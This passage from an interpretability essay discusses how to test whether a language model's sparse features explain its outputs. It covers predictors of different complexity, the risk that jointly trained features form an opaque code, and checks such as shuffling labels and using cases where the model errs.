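|---|---|
| The model's own later layers | The features keep what those layers need |
| A large network trained on feature activations | The information is in the features in some form |
| One weighted sum from features to logits, for all texts | The features' effects are close to additive and stable across contexts |
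| A short list of written rules, including interactions | Someone has found regularities that a person can check |
| A person who sees the context, the labels and the strengths | The labels and the person's knowledge are enough |

A large network can predict the output well by learning millions of weights that are as hard to understand as the model's own. The researchers would then have two networks to explain instead of one. Limiting the number of active features doesn't prevent this. In Kaneko and colleagues' version of GPT-2 Large, 32 of 20,480 features are active, which allows about 10¹⁰² possible sets. Even without the features' strengths, the choice of set can convey about 340 bits, more than 20 times the 16 bits needed to identify one token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

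This is a particular risk if the features and the predictor are trained together only to predict the output. The features could then become a private code. For example, features 12 and 907 together might mean "Austin", though neither has anything to do with Texas or capitals. The predictor would still score perfectly. Training the features first could make this less likely, as could requiring each feature to have a label that predicts its activation on new text.

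Another difficulty is that a language model used as the predictor can rely on facts from its own training. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the labels "Texas" and "capital", it will output "Austin" whether or not the target model combines these features as the labels suggest. Some of these facts also improve predictions from the context alone, so the baseline removes part of the advantage, but a label can still lead the predictor to use a fact that it didn't use with the context alone.

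Cases where the target makes a mistake are therefore especially valuable. If the target answers "Houston", a predictor that relies on world knowledge will be wrong, while one that uses the features may predict the error. Altering the activations produces many such cases. Another check is to randomly shuffle the labels among the features. A predictor that relies on the labels' meaning should then do much worse, unless it has been able to learn the new arrangement from examples. If the score barely changes, the predictor's success came from something other than the meaning of the labels.

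A strict limit has drawbacks too. The weighted sum in the table would fail even on the "and" unit, and a person would fail on many tokens just because nobody can weigh 200 active features in their head, even with a list of every effect and interaction. Allowing a calculator, but only for rules that someone has written down beforehand, seems a better compromise. Researchers could then plot the gain against the number of rules. Compact proofs involve a similar trade-off between accuracy and length.

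If a few hundred rules closed most of the gap on new text and after new interventions, that would be strong evidence that the features combine predictably. If closing the gap took millions of rules, the features might still determine the output, but the rules would be little easier to understand than the original weights.
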